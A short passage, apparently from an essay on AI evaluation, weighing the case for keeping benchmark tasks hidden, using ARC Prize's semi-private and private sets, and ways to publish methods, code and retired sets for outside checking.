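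The case for hidden tasks is stronger when the aim is to compare models, especially when there are few settings and a public copy would soon enter the training data. Hidden tasks are least protected when ARC Prize tests commercial models, because it has to send companies the semi-private tasks and trust that they won't keep copies. It can't use the fully private set to check these models without sending out those tasks too. Competition entrants hand over their code, so ARC Prize can test it on tasks that no outside company's server has received.

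Publishing everything except the test tasks reduces some of the drawbacks of keeping them secret. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and results on public games, and entrants must publish their methods to win prize money. If designers described in detail how they made the hidden tasks, outsiders could build a comparable test, as Recht and colleagues did from ImageNet's documentation. Designers could also publish each hidden set after replacing it, so that other researchers could check the old scores and examine the failures.
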